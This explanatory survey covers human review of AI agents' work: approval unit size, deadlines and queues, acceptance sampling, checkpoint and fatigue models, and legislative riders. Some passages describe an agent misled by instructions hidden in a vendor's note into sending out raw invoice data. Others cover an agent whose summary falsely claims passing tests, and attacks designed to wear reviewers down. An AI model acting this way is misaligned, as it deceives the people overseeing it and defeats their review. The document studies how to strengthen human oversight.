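# Approval Size and Time Pressure in Human Review of AI Agents' Work

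## What a person approves when an agent does the work

An AI agent is software, usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal by taking actions such as reading files, running commands, filling in web forms and sending messages. Definitions vary. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued thirty prominent agents and included a system only if it could work with little supervision, break a broad goal into steps, change things outside the conversation and handle loosely worded instructions.

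Because an agent's actions can delete data or spend money, many agents stop at certain points and wait for a person to say yes or no. Whoever sets up these checks decides how much the person must accept or reject at once and how long they have to review it.

### One coding task, from prompt to pull request

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to refactor a web shop's login code, which means reorganising it without changing what it does. The agent reads the existing files, works out what to change, makes the edits, runs the tests and hands over the result.

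Before each step, the developer may get an action prompt, which is a request to approve a single agent action, such as one command. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a Manual mode that stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) say in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that a refactoring job like this one can set off dozens of such prompts.

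Plan approval is a decision on the proposed course of work before the work starts. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads the code and writes a proposal, and normally cannot edit the source until the developer accepts it. When accepting, the developer also chooses how the agent will proceed. One option lets it continue in "auto mode", where a second model reviews actions in the developer's place. Another requires the developer to approve every edit by hand. A single keypress can therefore both approve the plan and determine how many later decisions the developer will be asked to make.

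Result approval is a decision on finished work. For code, that work is usually a pull request, a proposed set of changes submitted for review before it joins the shared code. GitHub's *About pull requests* explains that a pull request gathers the discussion, the automated test results and the "diff", a view of what changed, in one place. In code review, a person reads the changes and can comment, approve them or request further changes. GitHub's *Pull request reviews* notes that a project's administrators can require an approval before anyone merges the code. Under the rules in GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, a developer who assigns work to GitHub's own agent cannot supply the required approval for its pull request. A colleague has to approve it, and that colleague may not have seen the plan or any of the prompts.

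An agent can also stop at a checkpoint partway through so that a person can confirm the work so far. Practitioners mix these methods. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of those who answered the questions on oversight, about half set limits in advance, 69 percent interrupt or redirect the agent while it works, and 52 percent check the output at the end.

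These methods are not interchangeable. The code can be wrong even when the plan is sensible. An action prompt concerns something real and specific, but it may leave out what makes the action bad. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note mislead the agent into copying raw invoice rows into a file, and some steps later it asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved, the tool is permitted and the file name is unremarkable, so even a person who reads the prompt with complete attention cannot see the problem from it.

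### The approval unit

An approval unit is everything a reviewer must accept or reject as a whole in one decision. Its size is also called approval granularity. Calling an approval "big" or "small" is imprecise because approval units vary in length, in whether they mix purposes, and in how often they arrive, and each of these can change without the others.

Length is the amount a reviewer has to inspect. Google's *Small CLs*, a guide for its programmers, says that a changelist (CL, roughly a pull request) of 100 lines is usually reasonable and one of 1,000 lines is usually too large. The line count is only a guide, since a 200-line change might be fine in one file but would usually be too large if spread across 50 files. A command's visible length can be badly misleading. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to approve `python3 setup.py`, which looks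 routine but runs whatever code the script contains.

A tangled change puts unrelated purposes into a single approval unit. Google's guide sets the right size at "one self-contained change" and advises programmers to keep a refactoring apart from a bug fix. Renaming one function everywhere in a program might touch 600 lines and still have one purpose, while a 30-line change is tangled if it renames a variable, updates a library and keeps shoppers logged in for a month instead of an hour. Such a unit is also a bundle, meaning that someone could have decided its parts separately. If the month-long login would probably be rejected on its own and gets through because the reviewer wants the rest, it is a rider. The reviewer of a pull request can ask for changes, which adds another round of review, but someone who can only answer yes or no has to accept or reject the whole bundle.

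Frequency is how often the person is asked for approval. It usually rises as units get smaller, but size doesn't fully determine it. A colleague who opens eight small pull requests together is interrupted once, while eight prompts scattered over an afternoon would interrupt them eight times. A standing rule that lets the agent run the tests without asking reduces the number of prompts without changing the length of those that remain.

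Suppose the login refactoring changes 800 lines. A single pull request would require one decision. Eight pull requests of 100 lines each would fit Google's rule of thumb and require eight decisions. If the developer approves every edit as it happens, the same work might take sixty decisions, each covering about thirteen lines.

The number of lines to read is the same each time. Splitting the work gives the reviewer more control, since one yes-or-no decision has two possible outcomes and eight have 256, though pieces of software depend on each other and many of those combinations would not run. But the reviewer loses sight of the whole, as with the invoices, and also loses time. In an experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people took a median of 16 seconds over a plain action prompt. At that pace, sixty prompts take sixteen minutes, not counting the effort of returning to other work between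 them. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues complained that the prompts cancel out the speed an agent is supposed to bring: "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

### Approval units in current products

Wang and colleagues reviewed 59 academic papers, 21 agent products and 26 security plugins as they stood in April 2026. Fifteen of the 21 products prompted users for approval while the agent was running. The amount of work covered by each approval varied a good deal.

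| Approval unit | What one decision covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Command | One literal command | Claude Code, Cursor, Manus, Windsurf |
| Tool call | One use of a general tool, whatever the exact command | ChatGPT Actions, LangChain |
| Session | Later actions that an earlier grant covers | Copilot CLI's session-wide permissions, Claude Code's "always allow" |
| Plan | The proposed course of work | Devin, which asks again at the pull request |

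In some products, what a person approves at one time depends on risk. OpenAI's Codex runs anything inside a sandbox, a restricted part of the machine, without asking, and prompts the person only when an action would reach outside it. How much each approval covers therefore depends on where the sandbox's limits are set.

Two patterns in the survey affect how well people can check an agent's work. The most detailed displays, diffs and written plans, come with the less common kinds of approval, while the everyday per-command prompt tends to show a single line of raw command text. Session-wide permissions also mostly grow, because each "always allow" adds to what the agent may do unseen and few products offer a way to reduce the total.

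Wang and colleagues surveyed designs using public documentation and ran no user study, so their counts cannot show whether people catch more mistakes with one unit of approval than with another. One of their conclusions is also out of date. They found that no deployed product relied on a language model alone to decide whether an action was safe. Anthropic has since made auto mode the default for interactive Claude Code sessions in the terminal and in the VS Code editor. In auto mode, a model reviews actions alongside fixed rules, and the product goes back to prompting the person after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in total. Still, a developer who keeps the default will see few routine action prompts, so the finished change becomes the main thing to check.

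Approval prompts were already less frequent outside programming. In the catalogue by Staufer and colleagues, browser agents ask for approval before high-risk steps such as logging in or paying, if they ask at all. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds that approval of every action is "already showing strain", and cites Microsoft's argument that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a human reviewer.

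### Two ways to get an approval wrong

A wrong approval is accepting something the reviewer would have rejected on full inspection, and a wrong rejection is rejecting something they would have accepted. Because the standard is the reviewer's own informed judgement, a developer who understands a risky command and runs it anyway has not made a wrong approval, even if the result is bad.

Hossain and colleagues measured how often people approved unsafe requests and how often they rejected legitimate ones. They gave 80 volunteers twelve requests each, half of which violated the user's instructions, and varied how much the approval screen displayed. With a conventional prompt, people approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests and rejected 10 of 120 legitimate ones. The researchers warn against reporting only the first number, because an interface that led people to reject everything would score perfectly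 on it.

The conventional prompt did not display the user's original instruction, so the 66 approvals should not be read as carelessness. A separate group who saw the instruction and a full log of earlier steps approved 39 of 120, and their median decision took 39 seconds instead of 16. Each group had only twenty people, and the researchers call their analysis exploratory, but it makes sense that leaving information off the screen causes some wrong approvals and that adding it back increases reading time.

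An approval rate alone doesn't measure how often a reviewer approves bad requests or refuses good ones. If 10 of 1,000 requests are bad, a perfect reviewer approves 990, a rate of 99 percent. A reviewer who approves all 10 bad requests and refuses 10 good ones has the same rate. Users reportedly approve 93 percent of prompts in Claude Code, but nobody can tell whether that is too high without knowing how many requests should have been refused. Researchers often address this by planting errors, called seeded faults, in the material and counting who catches them. They can also label every action in a simulated task beforehand as needed or unwanted. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) does this. In the group who had written their own permission rules, people had personally approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead.

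Wrong approvals are often attributed to automation bias or approval fatigue. Automation bias is following a machine's output when other available evidence shows it is wrong. For example, an agent reports in its summary that all tests passed, and the reviewer approves the work because of the summary even though the log lists two failures. This can happen on the first request of the day, whereas approval fatigue is a decline in scrutiny as a person answers many requests. Attackers may be able to exploit either one. The Singapore Consensus describes work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries.

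Fatigue is hard to distinguish from well-earned trust by watching a reviewer, because both lead to faster approvals. A third of the practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' permission questions said they had become less careful about requests over time, and the researchers suspect the true share is higher. Nearly as many said they watch an agent less closely once it has proved reliable, which could be sensible. For this reason, Salerno and colleagues warn against treating a run of approvals as a sign of what the user wants.

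### Deadlines, quotas and queues

A reviewer is under time pressure when they have less time than they would choose to take. The several sources of this pressure interact differently with the size of the approval unit.

A deadline is a fixed time by which the decision, or the product that depends on it, has to be ready. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees said "I need to deliver this in 3 hours", so "I'm not going to read anything". The interviewee planned to test the result afterwards and ship it if it worked. Splitting the work does not add time before a deadline, but a reviewer with two hours for 800 lines in eight parts can approve five properly and leave three undecided. If the 800 lines are a single unit, the reviewer has to make one decision about all of them when the two hours end, including the lines nobody has read.

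A quota is the number of decisions a reviewer must make in a given period. If the quota is eight pull requests in an eight-hour day, each gets an hour on average, whatever its length. Splitting the 800-line refactoring into eight pull requests therefore raises its average review time from one hour to eight.

A queue of waiting work puts time pressure on a reviewer even when nobody has set a time limit, because the reviewer knows that every extra minute on one item delays the next. An action prompt creates a very short queue, often just one agent that sits idle until the person answers. Pull requests create longer queues, and splitting them into smaller ones can multiply the waiting. According to Google's guide, a programmer who waits for approval of each small change before writing the next will waste a lot of time, so it suggests starting the next change on top of the unapproved one.

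Agents can produce work faster than people can review it. Suppose a team's agents open six pull requests a day, each needs an hour of review, and the reviewer has four hours a day. Either the backlog grows by two pull requests a day, or the reviewer spends only forty minutes on each.

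## Models of how often a person should be asked

A reviewer who has forty minutes to do an hour's reading has to leave some of it unread. Suppose an agent hands over 20 files, one of which is faulty, and the reviewer has time to read only five, picked at random. There is a 75 percent chance that the faulty file is not among the five, in which case the reviewer approves it unread along with the rest.

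Splitting the work into four pull requests of five files doesn't change this by itself. If the reviewer only has time for five files, they can read one pull request completely or some files from each. Either way, they read a quarter of the files and will miss the fault 75 percent of the time.

Splitting helps if it gets the reviewer to read more. If each of the four pull requests comes with enough time to read five files, the reviewer reads all 20. Splitting also helps if it shows the reviewer where to look. Suppose one of the four is titled "change how passwords are stored" and has a 60 percent chance of containing the fault. A reviewer who spends all their time on it misses the fault only 40 percent of the time. A good description on a single 20-file pull request could have given them the same information, though. The reviewer can also refuse to approve what they haven't read, but then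 somebody has to find time to read it later.

### Acceptance sampling

Manufacturers face the same problem with deliveries of parts, and they have had a theory of it since the 1920s. In acceptance sampling, an inspector tests a random sample from a batch, called a lot, and accepts or rejects the whole lot on the result, so the lot is an approval unit. According to *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, in the statistics handbook of the US standards agency NIST, the American military first used the method on bullets in the Second World War. Testing every bullet would have left none to ship, but without any tests, soldiers risked having duds in battle.

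A sampling plan needs two numbers: how many items to inspect (n) and the largest number of defective items the sample may contain if the lot is to pass (c). For a lot of N items, D of them defective, *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives the probability of acceptance as

$$P(\text{accept})=\sum_{i=0}^{c}\frac{\binom{D}{i}\binom{N-D}{n-i}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

Each term in the sum is the share of all possible samples that contain exactly i defective items. In the file example, N is 20, D is 1, n is 5 and c is 0. There are 15,504 ways to choose five files from 20, and 11,628 of them leave out the faulty one, which gives 0.75.

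When a lot is much bigger than the sample, the lot's size hardly affects the chance of finding defects. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* then uses a simpler formula that depends only on the sample and the fraction of items that are defective. If 5 percent of the items are defective, a sample of 20 contains no defective items about 36 percent of the time, whether the lot holds a thousand items or a million.

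*Acceptance Sampling*, a chapter of the textbook *Statistical Quality Control*, describes the mistake, once common in industry, of inspecting a fixed percentage of every lot. This practice favors suppliers of poor-quality parts when lots are small. If inspectors check a tenth of each lot and reject any lot whose sample contains a defective item, a lot of 50 that is 4 percent defective passes 81 percent of the time. At the same defect rate, a lot of 200 passes 42 percent of the time, and a lot of 1,000 less than 2 percent.

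Both plans inspect 100 items, either five from each of 20 small lots or a tenth of one lot of 1,000. The chance of finding at least one bad item is also nearly the same, a little over 98 percent. The results differ because a single find in the big lot stops all 1,000 items, while a find in a small lot stops only 50. If each small lot contains two bad items, about 16 of the 20 lots will pass, and 32 of the 40 bad items will be in them.

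This matters most when an agent's mistakes have a common cause. If the agent misunderstood the task, an error in one small pull request is evidence against the other seven, and a reviewer who treats the eight decisions as separate ignores that evidence. If the errors are unrelated, stopping all the work because of one error mostly delays good work.

Factories often inspect every item in a rejected lot and replace the bad ones. NIST works through a plan for lots of 10,000 that samples 52 items and accepts the lot if no more than three are defective. If 1 percent of incoming items are bad, about 1 percent of outgoing items are too, since nearly every lot passes. If 12 percent are bad, most lots fail and get a full inspection, so only 1.4 percent of outgoing items are bad. Output is worst, at 3.7 percent bad, when around 6 percent of incoming items are bad, because lots still pass fairly often.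 Similarly, a reviewer who spot-checks could let through more errors from an agent that is usually right than from a less reliable one.

Inspectors can also save effort by sampling in two rounds. In an example from *Attribute Sampling Plans*, the inspector checks 88 items from a lot of 1,000, accepts the lot if at most one is defective, rejects it if four or more are, and otherwise checks another 88. If 5 percent of the lot is defective, this plan accepts it just under 8 percent of the time, about as often as a single sample of 134 would, but with fewer inspections on average. A code reviewer does something similar when they notice an odd line and read the rest more carefully.

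The comparison with bolts is imperfect because it assumes that an inspector who picks up a bad bolt will recognise it, whereas a reviewer can read a faulty file and see nothing wrong. If reviewers miss the fault 40 percent of the time when reading the faulty file, the chance of catching it in the 20 files falls from 25 percent to 15 percent. Files can also depend on each other, unlike bolts, so two that each look fine may fail together.

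### The checkpoint model

Sampling theory deals with finished goods, but an agent works in steps, and an early mistake can spoil all the later work that depends on it. The timing of a check therefore matters as well as its thoroughness. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) presents a model for choosing where in a task the agent should stop for a checkpoint.

The researchers first watched eight people supervise existing agents on five tasks, such as booking a trip and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven disliked seeing the work only at the end. Checking every step didn't appeal either, and one participant said that in that case "I'd rather do it myself".

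Most of the sessions followed the same cycle. The person checked the result against what they had asked for. If it looked wrong, they went through the steps from the beginning until they found the first bad one. They then told the agent what to do differently, and it redid everything from that step onwards.

The model adds up the time this takes. Suppose the person has verified the work up to step i and the next checkpoint comes after step j. Write T[i, j] for the expected time to finish the task from there, and V(i) for the lowest value of T[i, j] that any choice of j can give. Then

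$$T[i,j]=\text{confirm}_j+P(\text{no error})\,V(j)+\sum_{m=i+1}^{j}P(\text{first error at }m)\,\bigl(\text{repair}_m+V(m-1)\bigr)$$

where the repair time for a first error at step m is

$$\text{repair}_m=(\text{inspect}_{i+1}+\dots+\text{inspect}_m)+\text{correct}_m+(\text{redo}_m+\dots+\text{redo}_j)$$

The person always spends time on the confirmation. If the stretch contains no error, they carry on from step j. If the first error is at step m, they inspect the steps up to m, explain the correction and wait while the agent redoes steps m to j. Even then, they can vouch only for the work before step m, so the remaining time is V(m − 1). The probability of each outcome comes from the agent's reliability at each step. For example, the chance that the first error is at the third step is the chance that the first two steps succeed and the third fails.

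Zhou and colleagues solve this by working backwards from the end of the task. A check always follows the last step, and once the work has passed it the remaining cost is zero. From the second-to-last step, the next checkpoint can go in only one place, so V is easy to find. One step earlier, it can go in two places, and the costs of both depend on the value just found. The calculation continues this way back to the start.

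A two-step task is small enough to work out by hand. The calculation counts every confirmation, inspection and redone step as one unit of time. It leaves out the first run, which takes the same time on any schedule, and correction time, because each error needs fixing no matter when someone finds it.

Suppose each step is 90 percent reliable and step 1 is known to be right. Checking step 2 takes 1 unit of effort. One time in ten the step is wrong, and the person spends 1 unit inspecting it and 1 redoing it, then is back where they started. The expected effort is therefore V(1) = 1 + 0.1 × (2 + V(1)), which gives 1.33. Checking after each step means going through this twice, for a total of 2.67.

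With a single check at the end, the check again adds 1 to the total, and in 81 percent of cases nothing more is added. In 10 percent of cases step 1 is wrong, so the person inspects one step, waits for two and is back at the start. In the other 9 percent only step 2 is wrong, so they inspect two steps, wait for one and still have the 1.33 to come. So V(0) = 1 + 0.1 × (3 + V(0)) + 0.09 × (3 + 1.33), which gives 1.88. The total is clearly lower with the single check.

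| Reliability of each step | One check at the end | A check after each step |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.88 | 2.67 |
| 80% | 2.95 | 3.50 |
| 70% | 4.30 | 4.57 |
| 50% | 8.50 | 8.00 |

The two schedules are equally efficient at a reliability of about 62 percent. Below that, the final check fails so often that it's worth catching a bad first step before the agent builds on it.

Longer tasks follow the same pattern. In a simulated image-editing job of 16 steps, Zhou and colleagues found that the best schedule has a check after nearly every step when reliability is 70 percent or lower, and a single check at the end when it is 99 percent. When a few steps in the middle were less reliable than the rest, the checks clustered around them. Checks were further apart when confirmations took longer. They were also further apart when diagnosing or redoing work was faster, because an error found late then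 takes less time to fix.

### The user study

The researchers then tested their schedules on 48 people from a university community, comparing them with a single check at the end. Participants supervised a simulated agent that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game, in tasks of 8 to 16 steps. The average task took 229 seconds with intermediate checkpoints and 265 seconds with only the final check, a reduction of 13.54 percent, and 39 of the 48 participants (81 percent) preferred the intermediate checkpoints. Each confirmation was 38 percent quicker because there was less to review.

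The time saved depended heavily on where the error occurred. Intermediate checks cut the time by about 29 percent for early errors, made almost no difference (2 percent) for errors in the middle, and added 4.5 percent for late ones. Averaged over both schedules, waiting for the agent took up 78 percent of the time. The saving therefore comes mainly from work the agent didn't have to redo, and it would shrink with a faster agent.

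The researchers planted an error in every run they compared and gave each participant one extra run without errors. At the reliabilities they assumed for the three tasks, about a third of real runs would have no errors, and the extra checkpoints would only add time to those runs. The saving in everyday use could well be smaller than 13.54 percent, although real runs can also contain several errors, which would increase the saving. Nobody in the study had to check every step, so it can't show how much better the chosen schedule is than constant checking.

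A bigger limitation for the quality of approvals is that the model minimises time and assumes the checker never misses an error. Once the person has confirmed a step, the model counts all the work up to it as correct. But the first eight participants failed to identify an existing error in five of their 40 sessions. Two of those sessions involved hotel bookings where it was debatable what counted as wrong. In the other three, participants could see that the cooking game had gone badly but couldn't find the step that caused it. The model also can't represent a mistake that redoing the work won't fix, such as an email to the wrong person. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding compulsory checkpoints for actions like that, however reliable the agent is.

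### What a check costs and how often it fails

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, studied a simpler arrangement that has a neat solution. The agent's work is checked every k steps, and if the check fails the agent redoes the whole stretch. If each step goes wrong with probability ε and a check costs as much as c steps, the average cost of an n-step task is

$$T(k)=\frac{n}{k}\,(k+c)\,(1-\varepsilon)^{-k}$$

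When errors are rare, the best interval between checks is close to √(c/ε) steps, where c is the work a check takes, measured in steps, and ε is the error rate per step. With a 1 percent error rate and a check that takes as much work as four steps, this formula gives 20 steps, while the exact answer is 18. An agent that makes four times as many errors needs checking about twice as often.

This holds only if a check takes the same effort however much work it covers. That is roughly true of clicking a button to run some tests, but reading 800 lines takes longer than reading 100. Zhao and colleagues show that if the effort grows in proportion to the amount of work checked, it is best to check after every step. Grouping steps then saves no checking effort, and each failure wastes more work.

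A human reviewer is somewhere in between, losing a fixed amount of time to each interruption and spending more time on every step they read. Including both in the formula is equivalent to dividing the fixed time by one plus the reading time per step. If an interruption takes four steps' worth of time and reading takes three for each step, the best interval drops from about 20 steps to about 10. So the case for large approval units rests on the time lost to interruptions, and it gets weaker the more carefully the person reads.

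Zhao and colleagues tested their formula on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, using chains of arithmetic with automatic checks instead of human ones. Of the intervals they tried, 4, 8 and 16 steps required the least total work when a check counted as 1, 4 and 16 steps respectively, as they had predicted. The same model also got the right final answer on 65 of 70 chains of 16 linked maths problems with no checks along the way, which implies a reliability above 99 percent per problem. Zhou and colleagues had based their reliabilities of around 90 percent on much weaker agents. If current agents do as well on office tasks as on maths problems, a schedule that only minimises time will often have a single check at the end.

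Zhao and colleagues also give a formula for a checker who makes mistakes. Suppose the checker approves wrong steps with probability a and rejects right ones with probability b, and the agent makes a fresh attempt after each rejection. The chance that an approved step is wrong is then

$$q=\frac{\varepsilon a}{\varepsilon a+(1-\varepsilon)(1-b)}$$

Hossain and colleagues found that people shown a conventional action prompt approved 55 percent of unsafe requests and rejected 8 percent of legitimate ones. If reviewers with these rates check an agent that gets one step in ten wrong, the error rate falls to about 6 percent. Over ten steps, the chance of at least one error falls from 65 percent to just under half, even though a person has approved every step. Reviewers should do better with a prompt that shows more, but these results are far less accurate than those of the perfect checker in the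 checkpoint model.

A second check of the same quality would lower the error rate to 3.8 percent, but only if the two checks fail independently. They probably wouldn't if the same person looked at the same screen again.

### Checking less when work piles up

The calculations so far treat a reviewer's care as fixed. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, let the reviewer decide how long to spend on each piece of AI-drafted work while other pieces wait. Their reviewer glances at a draft, estimates the probability that it contains an error, and reads it properly only if that probability is above

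$$\pi^{*}=\frac{\theta}{\kappa K}$$

Here K is the loss if an error gets through, κ is how quickly reading finds errors, and θ is the cost of the reviewer's time, which includes the delay to everything else in the queue. As the queue grows, θ rises, so the reviewer lets more drafts through unread and spends less time on the rest.

In one worked example, risky drafts become more common. They take longer to check, so the queue grows and the reviewer's time becomes scarcer. The chance of error at which a draft is worth reading rises from about 11 percent to 33 percent. A draft with a 25 percent chance of containing an error would have got about 25 minutes of reading before the change, but gets none afterwards. The reviewer is making the best use of limited time, not growing tired or trusting the drafts too much, so a fall in scrutiny during a busy period isn't necessarily a sign of approval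 fatigue.

Errors that get through can also come back as repair work for the same people. Bartolucci and Vivo give an example in which AI drafting cuts the average human time per task from 60 minutes to 51, but 15 percent of tasks return for repairs, some of them long. Unless the team was already close to capacity, the occasional long repair makes the average wait longer than it was without AI. These results are all theoretical and use chosen inputs, with no observations of reviewers.

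### The capacity model

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models a reviewer who gets tired. A program called a guard gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. It lets actions that score below a cut-off run and asks the reviewer about the rest, so a lower cut-off means asking more often.

The reviewer's reliability, meaning the chance that they stop a dangerous action when asked about it, depends on how many requests they have already handled (ℓ) and on their capacity (C):

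$$r(\ell)=\max\bigl(0.2,\;1-0.02\times\max(0,\;\ell-C)\bigr)$$

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 requests stops every dangerous action among the first 25, and the share they stop then falls by two percentage points with each further request. It reaches 60 percent after 45 requests and stays at 20 percent from 65 onwards.

In the model, dangerous actions can get through if the guard asks too rarely and lets them run without review, or if it asks so often that the worn-out reviewer approves them. Turan ran the model on 125 coding-agent actions and compared asking about every action with asking at the best rate.

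| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to ask about | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through when asking about everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In Turan's model, safety rises and then falls as the guard asks the person more often, because extra checks eventually make the person worse at checking. Zhou and colleagues' simulations produced a similar curve, but because too few and too many checkpoints both wasted time.

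The percentages mean little for everyday use. Turan deliberately chose hard cases and labelled them personally, and two-thirds of the 125 actions fell into the categories that should require approval. The guard was also poor at telling dangerous actions from safe ones, and had to ask about practically every safe action to ensure that no dangerous one ran without approval.

Turan assumed the reliability curve instead of measuring it, and says the inverted U follows directly from that assumption, so it isn't a finding about people. A different curve can reverse the result. Suppose 10 of 100 actions are dangerous, and the guard asks a fresh reviewer about only the 40 that look riskiest, which include eight of the dangerous ones. The reviewer stops all eight. Asked about all 100, a reviewer who stops an average of 60 percent of the dangerous actions stops six, which is worse, but one who averages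 90 percent stops nine, which is better. Asking less is safer only if tiredness makes the reviewer miss more dangerous actions than the guard fails to flag.

Other curves are plausible. Turan took the idea of a tiring reviewer from *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026), which trained a system to divide image-labelling between an AI and a person. The simulated person in that paper improves during a warm-up and then declines. Accuracy in its three example curves never falls below 50 to 70 percent, compared with Turan's floor of 20 percent. Zhang and colleagues based the shape on psychological research into fatigue, not on measurements of people reviewing agents. Data from real sessions would be needed to find out how steep the decline is.

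Turan's model also ignores the size of each request. In the model, approving one short command tires the reviewer as much as approving 800 changed lines. Someone could therefore improve the results by merging ten requests into one, even though the reviewer would have ten times as much to read per request. A bad action could also get approved along with the rest, like a rider on a bill.

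## All-or-nothing votes in theory and in legislatures

Legislatures have long struggled with riders. According to Briffault's *The Single-Subject Rule* (2019), scholars trace the rule against mixing unrelated matters in one law back to the Roman Republic. In 1702 Queen Anne ordered the governor of New Jersey not to allow such mixing.

A legislator who votes for a bill containing a bad provision may have knowingly accepted the provision to get the rest of the bill passed, or may not have noticed it. The recorded vote is the same in both cases, but the remedies are different.

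### A take-it-or-leave-it offer

Suppose the main part of a bill is worth +10 to a legislator and a rider is worth −4. If the bill fails, nothing changes, which counts as 0. The whole bill is worth +6, so a legislator who has read all of it should still vote yes. With a separate vote on each part, the same legislator would keep the main part, reject the rider and end up with +10.

Whoever writes the bill can take advantage of this by adding a rider almost as bad as −10, and the legislator would still do better to vote yes. The rider could be even worse if a no vote did real damage. If the government would shut down without the bill, and the legislator values a shutdown at −20, voting yes is better even with a rider worth −29.

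Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, worked this out for public spending. In their model, an official called the setter proposes a budget and wants the largest one that will pass. Voters can only accept it or fall back on an amount that the law fixes in advance. The setter's problem is

$$\max_E\; E\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_i(E)\ge u_i(q)\ \text{ for at least half the voters}$$

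where V_i(E) is what spending E is worth to voter i, and u_i(q) is what the fallback q is worth to them.

Suppose the deciding voter wants a school budget of $10 million and considers a budget that is too high as bad as one that is too low by the same amount. The setter can get this voter to approve $12 million if a no vote leaves the schools with $8 million, and can get the same voter to approve $20 million if a no vote leaves them with nothing.

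Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more money voters will approve for a new one. If it is bad enough, every voter would prefer a cheaper replacement to the one they end up approving, but the cheaper one isn't on the ballot. Most voters can be better off when the setter can raise some tax without asking them, because a no vote then no longer means getting nothing.

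Everyone in the model has full information, so extra reading time would not change any vote. Rosenthal (2012), in *The Setter Model*, acknowledges that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics. The model also covers only one vote. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, let the setter make a series of proposals, each voted on against whatever policy the earlier votes put in place. Voters look ahead and the setter cannot make binding promises, but the setter's favourite outcome still wins from any starting policy, provided the range of possible proposals is wide enough.

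When a person reviews an agent's work, the fallback is whatever happens after a rejection. The reviewer can be strict if rejecting the work loses only one edited file, but if it loses a day's work just before a release, they may knowingly let shoppers stay logged in for a month in order to keep the rest of the login refactoring.

### Riders that nobody noticed

Reading time matters when the reviewer might miss the rider. How much it helps depends on how bad the rider is and what the reviewer can do about it. This table shows the reviewer's outcome when the main part is worth +10 and rejecting everything is worth 0.

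| Rider | Reviewer misses it | Reviewer sees it but can only say yes or no | Reviewer sees it and can remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | +6 | +6 | +10 |
| −12 | −2 | 0 | +10 |

With the −4 rider, careful reading gains nothing unless the reviewer can also have the rider removed. With the −12 rider, reading prevents a loss, but if the only choice is yes or no, the reviewer has to give up the main part too. The only wrong approval in the table is the one where the reviewer misses the −12 rider, because only in that case would full inspection have changed a yes to a no.

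### Parts that only work together

Some bundles should stay whole because their parts are useless or harmful alone. Suppose an agent changes the format in which a shop stores passwords and updates the login code to read the new format. Approving both changes is fine, but approving only one locks every customer out.

People have non-separable preferences when what they want on one question depends on the answer to another. *A Problem with Referendums* (Lacy and Niou, 2000) shows that separate majority votes can then produce the result every voter ranks last. The textbook chapter *Trouble in Direct Democracy* illustrates how this could happen with three roommates who vote separately on buying a grill, a foosball table and faster internet. All three purchases pass, and the roommates can't afford them all.

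In *Sequential voting rules and multiple elections paradoxes*, Xia, Lang and Ying describe a town deciding whether to build a swimming pool and a tennis court. Two of its five voters want only the pool, two want only the court, and one wants both. If everyone votes for the facilities in their favourite plan, both pass 3–2, which is the outcome the first four voters like least.

The town could avoid this by voting on the pool first and announcing the result. Once the pool has passed, four voters oppose the court, and the town builds only the pool. Lacy and Niou favour voting in sequence for this reason, but it is less reliable with more questions. Xia and colleagues give an example with three questions in which voting in sequence produces a result that would lose a majority vote against all but one of the alternatives. *Strategic Sequential Voting in Multi-Issue Domains* has similar examples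 in which every voter plans ahead perfectly.

People could vote on complete packages instead, but ten yes-or-no questions make 1,024 packages. Xia and colleagues recommend looking for an order in which nobody's opinion on a question depends on the answers to later ones. Software changes sometimes have such an order. A reviewer may be able to judge a new storage format by itself and then judge the login code knowing which format the project will use, provided that neither goes live before both are ready.

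### Trades between people

Bundles also make bargains possible. Suppose two districts each have a veto over regional spending. A northern bridge is worth +5 to the north and −2 to the south, and a southern harbour is worth the reverse. If they vote on the projects separately, each district vetoes the other's. As a package, the two projects are worth +3 to each district, so neither vetoes it.

Logrolling is combining proposals that would each fail alone, so that their supporters add up to a majority. Briffault distinguishes it from attaching a rider to a bill that already has enough support. In practice the two can be hard to tell apart.

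A majority can also make a bargain at someone else's expense. In *Slicing and Bundling*, Câmara and Eguia (2017) imagine three voters and a proposer who wants to pass three policies.

| | Education | Gun control | Taxes | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | +3 | −2 | −2 | −1 |
| Voter 2 | −2 | +3 | −2 | −1 |
| Voter 3 | −2 | −2 | +3 | −1 |

Each policy fails 2–1 by itself. A bill that combines education and gun control is worth +1 to the first two voters and −4 to the third, so it passes. A bill with all three policies would fail unanimously.

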